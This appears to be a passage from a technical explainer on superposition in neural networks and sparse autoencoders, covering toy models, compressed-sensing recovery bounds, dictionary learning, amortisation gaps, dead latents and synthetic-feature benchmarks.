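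*Toy Models of Superposition* varied the frequency of one feature in a model that represented five features in two dimensions, with their directions forming a pentagon. The other four features were each active on 5% of inputs. When the varied feature became more frequent, the other features' directions moved away from its own. When it became about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the model stopped representing it and arranged the remaining four as two opposite pairs. If language models behave similarly, frequent features should overlap less with other features than rare ones do.

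The formula for random directions may overstate interference if a network can arrange its features according to which ones occur together. In the toy models, features that were always active together tended to have directions at right angles. For example, with two groups of ten such features in ten dimensions, the features within each group were nearly at right angles, so most of the overlap was between groups. When there were too few dimensions for this, features that occurred together lay side by side or merged into one. Features that never occurred together tended to point in opposite directions.

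*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that when features are correlated, interference from their overlap can strengthen the correct reading instead of adding noise. In its models, correlated features formed clusters and circles like those in language models. A circle of related features may therefore result from how a network compresses correlated data.

Elhage and colleagues write that "it's very unclear what to generalize" from their toy model to real networks. The toy model only has to reconstruct its input, and the experimenters choose its features and their importance. A language model has to compute new features as well as store existing ones, and may use some of them without needing their exact values.

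### Counting the possibilities

Counting the information an activation vector must contain also shows why sparsity helps. If 100 of a million features are active, there are about 2^1,470 possible sets of active features, so identifying the set takes about 1,470 bits. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, this is 0.36 bits per dimension. If each coefficient needs another 7 bits, the total is about 2,170 bits, which would fit even if every coordinate could take only two values.

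Specifying which 1,000 of the million features are active takes about 11,400 bits, or 2.8 per dimension. If each feature were independently active on half of all inputs, specifying the active ones would take a million bits, or 244 per dimension. Many networks store only 16 bits per dimension, so they could not hold this information however the feature directions were arranged.

The count sets a limit only because the coordinates have limited precision. With unlimited precision, a single number could encode any list of active features in its digits. The count also does not guarantee that the features can be read back from a particular set of directions. The plane of colours has room for both black and white, but the three chosen directions give them the same vector.

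### Evidence from trained networks

For language models, superposition "remains a hypothesis, not an established fact", according to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). The main difficulty is that the number of features is unknown.

The clearest case is the input of a language model, if each token counts as a feature. The smallest Pythia model fits about 50,000 token vectors into 512 dimensions, which shows that networks store many overlapping directions. This is also the easiest possible case, because only one token is active at each position, so the vectors do not interfere with each other.

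The last matrix of a language model scores the possible next tokens, so it has to distinguish them from one another. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) proposes that overlap between features helps explain why larger models perform better. If squared overlaps average 1/d, where d is the model's width, doubling the width should halve the error they cause. The paper reports that the loss of several language models fell with width roughly as 1/d^0.91, close to the predicted 1/d. It cautions that overlap was measured only in the last matrix, with tokens treated as features, so the match does not show that interference causes the improvement or that the middle layers use superposition.

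Older evidence comes from word embeddings. Arora and colleagues found that the vector for a word with several meanings is roughly a weighted sum of vectors for those meanings, and Templeton and colleagues trace the modern idea of superposition partly to this work. Ivanitskiy and colleagues give the example of "tie", whose vector combines directions for clothing and for competition results.

Polysemantic neurons are weaker evidence for superposition, although they originally motivated the hypothesis. Elhage and colleagues note that their models produce both polysemantic neurons and neurons that respond to a single feature, as real networks do. In the image classifier InceptionV1, later layers have more polysemantic neurons, which would fit the theory if the complex features of later layers are rarer. But a neuron can respond to several features without any superposition. In a layer of two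 neurons, for example, two features can have directions at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the neurons' axes. Both neurons then respond to both features, although the directions do not overlap. Shi and colleagues also cite experiments by Lecomte and colleagues in which random starting weights caused polysemantic neurons to form in networks with enough dimensions for every feature.

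### Measuring superposition as compression

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tried to measure superposition in trained networks directly. They trained an SAE on a layer, summed each latent's activity over many inputs, and divided by the total for all latents to get its share. From these shares they calculated an effective number of features, F, using the entropy count from the section on measuring sparsity, but for the whole dataset instead of a single input. They interpret F as the number of neurons the layer would need to encode its features without interference. They divide F by the actual number of neurons or dimensions and take a ratio above 1 as evidence of superposition.

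They tested the method on 100 toy models with 20 features and five dimensions. The results from SAEs had a correlation of 0.94 with reference values calculated from the toy models' weights. For one feedforward layer of Pythia-70M, which has 512 dimensions, the paper gives 5,600 effective features in one place and 10,000 in another. These figures would mean about 11 or 20 features per dimension.

The method assumes that features are directions, that SAE latents correspond to features, and that features contribute independently. Bereska and colleagues acknowledge that real networks violate these assumptions and recommend using the measure to compare networks rather than to count features. In one test with a weak L1 penalty, the feature count kept growing as they enlarged the dictionary, which they attribute to the SAE splitting features into smaller pieces.

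This splitting can change the ratio a lot, as in the example of the circle from the section on dense features. If 24 latents tile the circle evenly, F is 24. The circle lies in a two-dimensional plane, so the ratio is 24/2 = 12, even though the plane contains only one two-dimensional feature and no superposition.

The measure can also be far too low, because it gives rare features little weight. If a million on-off features had frequencies proportional to 1/i and the SAE found all of them, F would be about 11,000. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, the ratio would be 2.7 features per dimension instead of the actual 244.

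Bereska and colleagues also applied the measure to small transformers that reverse or sort short sequences, tasks in which most features are probably active on most inputs. As they forced the activations into fewer dimensions, the ratio rose to about 1 and then stopped rising, and further compression made the models fail. Bereska and colleagues think this is probably because these tasks lack the sparsity that superposition requires.

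## When sparsity allows features to be recovered

Storing a million features in 4,096 dimensions is useful only if a later layer, or a researcher, can recover their coefficients c₁ to cₙ from the activation vector x. This is hard even for someone who knows the direction of every feature, because x gives only d equations for n unknowns. The field of compressed sensing deals with the same problem for signals such as medical images, which a scanner may have to reconstruct from fewer measurements than the image has pixels. Training an SAE is harder still, because the researcher doesn't know the directions either.

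### Many codes for one vector

Suppose a layer has two dimensions and three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). An input activates only the third feature, with a coefficient of 1, so x = (0.6, 0.8). The coefficients

(0.6(1 − t), 0.8(1 − t), t)

reproduce x exactly for every number t, so the vector alone does not reveal which features are active. With a million features in 4,096 dimensions, there are at least 995,904 such numbers to choose freely.

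One way to choose a code is to minimise the sum of the squared coefficients. This gives t = ½ and the code (0.3, 0.4, 0.5), in which all three features are active. Minimising the number of nonzero coefficients instead gives t = 1 and the correct code, (0, 0, 1). But this is impractical for large dictionaries, because there are about 2^1,470 ways to pick 100 features out of a million.

L1 minimisation chooses the code with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients. In the example, the sum is 1.4 − 0.4t for t between 0 and 1 and larger outside this range, so the minimum is again at t = 1. The sum is smaller when x is represented by a single direction that points along it than by several directions that each point partly elsewhere. Computers can solve L1 minimisation efficiently, without trying every set of features.

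### When a sparse code is unique

A sparse code can be trusted only if no other equally sparse code produces the same vector. Whether another such code exists depends on the coherence, μ, which is the largest absolute overlap between any two directions.

Suppose that two different codes, each with at most k active features, produce the same vector. Subtracting one from the other gives a combination of at most 2k directions that adds up to zero. Scale this combination so that its largest coefficient is 1, and take the dot product of that coefficient's direction with the whole sum. The direction itself contributes 1, and each of the other 2k − 1 terms can cancel at most μ of it. The result must be zero, which is impossible if

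(2k − 1)μ < 1

Under this condition, L1 minimisation also finds the correct code. The condition is very strict because it covers the worst case, in which every overlap is as large as the largest one and has the least favourable sign. For a million random directions in 4,096 dimensions, μ is about 0.11, so the condition holds only up to about five active features. Directions that met the Welch bound, the smallest possible coherence, would raise the limit only to 32.

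The restricted isometry property gives a less pessimistic answer. It requires that every code c with at most 2k nonzero coefficients produces a vector of nearly the same length as c itself:

(1 − δ)‖c‖² ≤ ‖c₁v₁ + … + cₙvₙ‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖c‖²

If δ is below 1, two different k-sparse codes always produce different x. *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition* (Vompa, 2026) cites a stronger result by Candès. If δ is below √2 − 1, or about 0.41, L1 minimisation recovers every k-sparse code exactly, and a small amount of noise in x causes only a small error.

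Checking this property for a particular dictionary is impractical because it concerns every set of 2k directions. But random directions very probably have it if the number of dimensions is at least of the order of k ln(n/k), as Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026) note in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*. For a given k, the required number of dimensions grows only logarithmically with the number of features, which is why a layer can hold so many of them.

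### Thresholding compared with L1 minimisation

A much simpler way to read a feature is to take the dot product of its direction with x and count the feature as active if the result exceeds ½. In the previous section's example, which had a million random directions in 4,096 dimensions and 100 active features with coefficients of 1, this method gave about 700 false activations.

Raising the cut-off to 0.7 would reduce the false activations to about four but would miss about three active features. This works only because all the active features are equally strong. The same cut-off would miss about nine in ten features with a coefficient of 0.5.

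With fewer active features, a cut-off of ½ is good enough. The probability that an inactive feature has a reading above ½ is at most about e^(−d/(8k)), so the expected number of false activations is below 1 if

k < d / (8 ln n)

The limit here is about 37 active features. This estimate is cautious, since the expected number of false activations at k = 37 is only about 0.07. Vompa proves a stricter version, in which the errors of all n readings stay below ½ with probability at least 1 − δ if d ≥ 8k ln(2n/δ), where δ is now the allowed chance of failure. At δ = 0.01, this permits 26 active features.

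L1 minimisation can recover many more active features. If the feature directions are random and there is no noise, about 2k ln(n/k) dimensions are enough to recover a typical set of k active features out of n, meaning a set whose directions have no special relation to each other. For 100 active features out of a million, this is 200 × ln(10,000), or about 1,840 dimensions.

| Method | Dimensions needed for 100 active features | Active features that 4,096 dimensions allow |
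|---|---|---|
| Threshold at ½ | about 11,050 | 37 |
| L1 minimisation without noise | about 1,840 | about 246 |

The difference arises because thresholding treats each feature separately. A large dot product may come from the feature itself or from many small overlaps with other features, and thresholding cannot distinguish the two. L1 minimisation fits all the coefficients together, so any part of x attributed to one feature no longer counts as evidence for another.

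These limits are low compared with some estimates for language models. Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 dimensions, and the best L0 for its SAEs seemed to be around 200. If the model had a million features in random directions, thresholding at ½ would be reliable only up to about 21 active features. The model may arrange its features better than at random, or its later layers may work despite some false readings.

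### Typical and worst-case sets of features

Thresholding can fail with far fewer than 37 active features if they overlap heavily with an inactive one. In the example with a million random directions, the eight features that overlap most with a given inactive feature are usually enough to push its reading above ½, although a random set of eight would almost never do so. Recovery theorems therefore differ greatly depending on whether they cover typical sets of active features or every possible set.

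Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove results of both kinds for on-off features and the readout from the toy models, ReLU(Wᵀx + b). They count the readout as successful if its outputs are positive for exactly the active features. If each feature is active independently with the same probability, the readout succeeds with high probability for up to on the order of d/log n active features. This requires the feature directions to be spread evenly, with a coherence well below 1/log n.

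This is the same scaling as the limit of 37, but the theorem needs stricter conditions than the calculation. With a million features and a 1% chance of failure, the coherence must be below about 0.04. The random directions in the example have a coherence of 0.11, so the theorem doesn't apply to them, although thresholding would work.

If the readout must succeed for every set of up to k features, k can be at most on the order of √d. Ivanitskiy and colleagues calculate the exact limit for directions whose overlaps all have the same size, equal to the Welch bound. For a million directions in 4,096 dimensions, the limit would be 32, if such an arrangement exists. Most sets are easier to read out than the worst one, so the readout can sometimes succeed above the limit. For 50 directions in 25 dimensions the limit is three, but in their illustration the readout correctly identifies a set of six.

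A purely linear readout has no threshold, so the interference itself has to be small. Shi and colleagues describe a theorem by Garg, Kleinberg and Peng about a single linear map that reads every coefficient to within a fixed error, for every set of up to k active features with coefficients between −1 and 1. Such a map needs a width of at least the order of k² log(n/k)/log k, and a width of the order of k² log n is enough. Doubling the number of active features therefore roughly quadruples the required width, but only about doubles the width needed for L1 minimisation. The lower bound applies only if k is at most of the order of log n, so it does not cover 100 active features out of a million.

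Vompa points out that a quadratic number of dimensions is needed only to cover all sets at once. For any one set chosen without regard to the directions, on the order of k log n dimensions are enough, even for a linear readout.

Real inputs may be neither typical nor worst-case. Overlap between correlated features such as "Christmas" and "December" can strengthen the correct readings, but only when the features occur together. Vompa gives "Christmas in July" as an example of a combination that a model should also be able to read, but the overlap would wrongly suggest December there.

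### Learning the directions

Unknown feature directions can be recovered because different inputs activate different combinations of features. Suppose exactly two features are active on each input. Activation vectors with features A and B then lie in the plane that contains v_A and v_B, and those with A and C lie in another plane. The two planes intersect in a line along v_A. With enough data, one could find the planes and then obtain each direction from their intersections. With k active features, the planes become k-dimensional subspaces, but the argument is the same.

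The argument depends on several conditions:

- The activation vectors are sums of a few directions, with little noise.
- The directions are different enough that two sparse codes never produce the same vector.
- The coefficients vary enough for the data to fill out each subspace.
- Each feature occurs in enough different combinations that no other feature is present in all of them.

Even then, the order and scale of the directions are not determined. Doubling a direction and halving its coefficients leaves their product unchanged, so researchers usually fix the length of each direction at 1.

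*From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill et al., 2025) supports the first condition. It argues that networks trained to classify their inputs represent the underlying features linearly, provided the network preserves the information about them. It also compares an image classifier's activation vectors for an elephant, a pink ball, and both together. The sum of the first two vectors was close to the third. Across ten such examples, the similarity was significantly above a baseline, but adding the images' pixels did not have this effect. This is evidence that features combine by addition, but it does not show that few of them are active.

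Correlated features violate the last condition. If A and B always occur together, every subspace that contains v_A also contains v_B, so no intersection can separate them. If the ratio of their strengths is also constant, the data contain only one combined direction, and A and B are indistinguishable from a single feature.

General and specific concepts cause a similar problem. "Golden retriever" is active only when "dog" is active, while "dog" also occurs without it. We can then identify v_dog and the plane containing both directions from the data, but not which direction in that plane belongs to "golden retriever". Sparsity favours the wrong direction because an SAE can represent a golden retriever with one active latent instead of two. As in the two-feature example from the section on L0, it uses one latent for v_dog and another for v_dog + v_retriever, provided the two coefficients keep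 a constant ratio. Researchers call this absorption because the specific latent also represents the general concept, in place of the general latent.

Features that usually occur together are identifiable in principle if they sometimes occur apart, but examples of this may be scarce. Suppose A is active on 1 token in 10,000 and B accompanies it 99% of the time, always with the same strength. Then only one token in a million has A without B, which is about 8,000 tokens in a training set of 8 billion. An SAE that merged the two features would make an error only on tokens where they occur apart, so separating them would reduce the training loss very little.

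Shi and colleagues stress that accurate reconstruction is not enough to identify the true directions. They cite a proof by Chen and colleagues that one SAE variant recovers the features if the activations follow a particular statistical model. They also cite an analysis by Tang and colleagues in which the usual training objectives leave the directions undetermined. Applying either result to a language model would require showing that the model's activations meet the assumptions.

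### What a single-pass encoder can miss

An SAE with the right dictionary may still choose the wrong code. Sparse coding methods solve a new optimisation problem for each activation vector, whereas an SAE's encoder computes all its latents in one step. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes this as giving up some precision for speed. This loss is called the amortisation gap. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, the gap is zero only if the encoder is flexible enough, and trained well enough, to return the best sparse code for every vector.

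With three colours in a plane, each mixture of at most two colours has its own vector, but an encoder can still fail. The mixtures (0.1, 1, 0) and (0.1, 0, 1), written as strengths of red, green and blue, both contain a little red. The average of their vectors equals the vector for (0, 0.4, 0.4), which contains no red.

A ReLU latent is active when a weighted sum of the coordinates, plus a constant, is positive. If this sum is positive for both reddish colours, it is also positive for their average, so no encoder weights can make the latent for red correct on all three inputs. L1 minimisation with nonnegative coefficients gets all three right. A TopK encoder could also select the correct colours here, because it compares latents with each other.

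Iterative methods avoid the problem by revising their first guess. Matching pursuit picks the latent that fits best, subtracts its contribution, and repeats this on the remainder. Iterative hard thresholding computes the reconstruction error, uses it to correct all the coefficients at once, and keeps the k largest. Vompa built this method into an SAE and found that it recovered known features better than a single-pass encoder in a test with 1,024 features in 128 dimensions.

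The benefit was less consistent on real models. Vompa trained SAEs with 32 active latents on CLIP, an image model, and on the language model Qwen3-4B. For CLIP, explained variance rose from 0.70 with a single pass to 0.76 with either iterative method. For Qwen3-4B, it was already 0.999 and barely changed. Replacing Qwen3-4B's activations with reconstructions raised its loss by 0.10 for the single-pass SAE, 0.04 for matching pursuit and 0.13 for 16 rounds of hard thresholding. Vompa attributes this to a few extremely large coefficients in the language model, which suit matching pursuit because it removes the strongest contributions first.

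A more powerful encoder can also fit the activations better without recovering the features more accurately. The matching-pursuit SAEs that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested did this by exploiting overlaps between features. In Gemma 2, a more accurate search hardly reduced the error (see the section on dense features), so the encoder does not seem to be the main source of error in that model.

Some networks may also arrange their features so that a single-pass encoder can recover them. Liu and colleagues trained feature directions and a TopK encoder together, using the true features as the training target. Recovery was almost perfect when the number of dimensions was above a threshold on the order of k ln(n/k), and worse below it. SAEs trained only on the resulting activation vectors recovered the features less well. A single-pass encoder can therefore work well if the directions suit it,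 but SAE training may not find that encoder.

A language model has many layers and could in principle refine its readings of features step by step. Vompa suggests that such a model may therefore pack features more densely than a standard SAE can read, but describes the link to real language models as speculative.

### Shrunken coefficients and dead latents

In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined whether an ideally trained SAE would recover the true coefficients. They studied a simplified SAE that uses the same weights for encoding and decoding, with no constants and no sparsity penalty. They assumed that features sharing dimensions form opposite pairs or polygons, as in the toy models. They proved that, under these conditions, an SAE whose latents have exactly the true directions minimises the reconstruction loss. However, its coefficients can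 still be wrong.

In one of their examples, a feature with its own dimension has a strength of 0.5, and two features that point in opposite directions have strengths of 1.0 and 0.8. The SAE assigns the opposite pair strengths of 0.2 and 0, so the weakest of the three features appears to be the strongest. No other method could do better from the vector alone, because strengths of 0.2 and 0 produce the same vector as 1.0 and 0.8.

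Another example uses the same triangle of directions as the colours, with strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. Equal amounts of all three cancel, so the sparsest code for the resulting vector is (0.4, 0.2, 0). The SAE returns (0.3, 0, 0). Cancellation removes the third feature, but the second is lost only because the encoder computes each feature separately.

Cui and colleagues prove that these problems disappear when the features are extremely sparse, because almost every input then has at most one active feature. If the SAE has as many latents as there are features, the correct solution is the only one. Researchers estimate that language models have dozens or hundreds of active features, far more than this condition allows. However, the theorem does not apply directly to ordinary SAEs, because they have separate encoder weights and constants that can suppress interference. Cui and colleagues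 propose giving less weight in the reconstruction loss to neurons that mix many features, and report that this made the latents easier to interpret.

Other latents never activate. A ReLU passes no gradient when its input is negative, so training cannot correct these latents. Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026) argue in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* that such dead latents result partly from strong overlap between directions. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.99, moving the activation vector from one to the other changes it by only 0.14, while the correct code changes from (1, 0) to (0, 1), a distance of 1.41. The encoder therefore has to amplify the difference tenfold. At a similarity of 0.9, the factor is about three.

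Chaudhry and colleagues tested this with 1,024 known directions in 256 dimensions, 16 of them active at a time. They controlled the overlap by mixing a shared component into every direction. Without the shared component, all the SAE designs worked reasonably well. When the shared component raised the typical similarity between directions to about 0.9, TopK SAEs lost over 95% of their latents at typical sparsity levels.

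Chaudhry and colleagues propose adding a penalty on the squared coefficients, which makes the best code change less abruptly, and reducing the L1 penalty for latents that are often active. With these changes, about 41% of the latents were dead. The comparison put TopK at a disadvantage because they left out the extra loss terms that usually prevent dead latents in it. A similarity of 0.9 between all directions is extreme, so the test shows that strong overlap can cause dead latents, but not that it causes most dead latents in SAEs for language models.

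### Tests with known features

With artificial data, researchers can check directly whether an SAE has found the right directions. Korznikov and colleagues also ran their artificial-data test with all 3,200 features equally frequent. The features had random directions in 100 dimensions, and the SAEs had the correct number of latents and the correct L0. TopK SAEs recovered nearly all the directions. Three other SAE designs recovered almost none, although they explained 67 to 73% of the variance. Unequal frequencies alone therefore don't account for the poor results the researchers reported when frequencies were very unequal.

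TopK's success is surprising because this test has so few dimensions. The formula for L1 minimisation gives about 200 dimensions for 20 active features out of 3,200, but only about 100 were available. Even someone who knew the true directions probably couldn't recover the feature activations exactly for most inputs. Learning the directions can be easier than recovering the activations for a single input, because each direction appears in many inputs and the interference from other features partly averages out.

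In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's test, by contrast, the difficulty is in learning the feature directions, because the features are correlated and hierarchical. With known directions and no noise, L1 minimisation would need only about 420 of the test's 768 dimensions to read 34 active features out of 16,384. Thresholding at ½ would be reliable only up to about ten active features.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses this test set to check whether the usual scores for SAEs reflect their true quality. It measures true quality in two ways. The first pairs each latent with a different true feature and averages the cosine similarities of their directions. The second is the F1 score from the earlier tests, which depends on when the latents fire. An SAE can do well on one measure and badly on the other, for example if its directions are right but its thresholds are too low.

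For this data, at least, the main obstacle seems to be learning the dictionary, since even matching pursuit, which should be better at inferring codes, did not find the true directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso regard the test as a minimum standard because the artificial activations are built as sparse sums of fixed directions, and a real network's activations may not have that structure.
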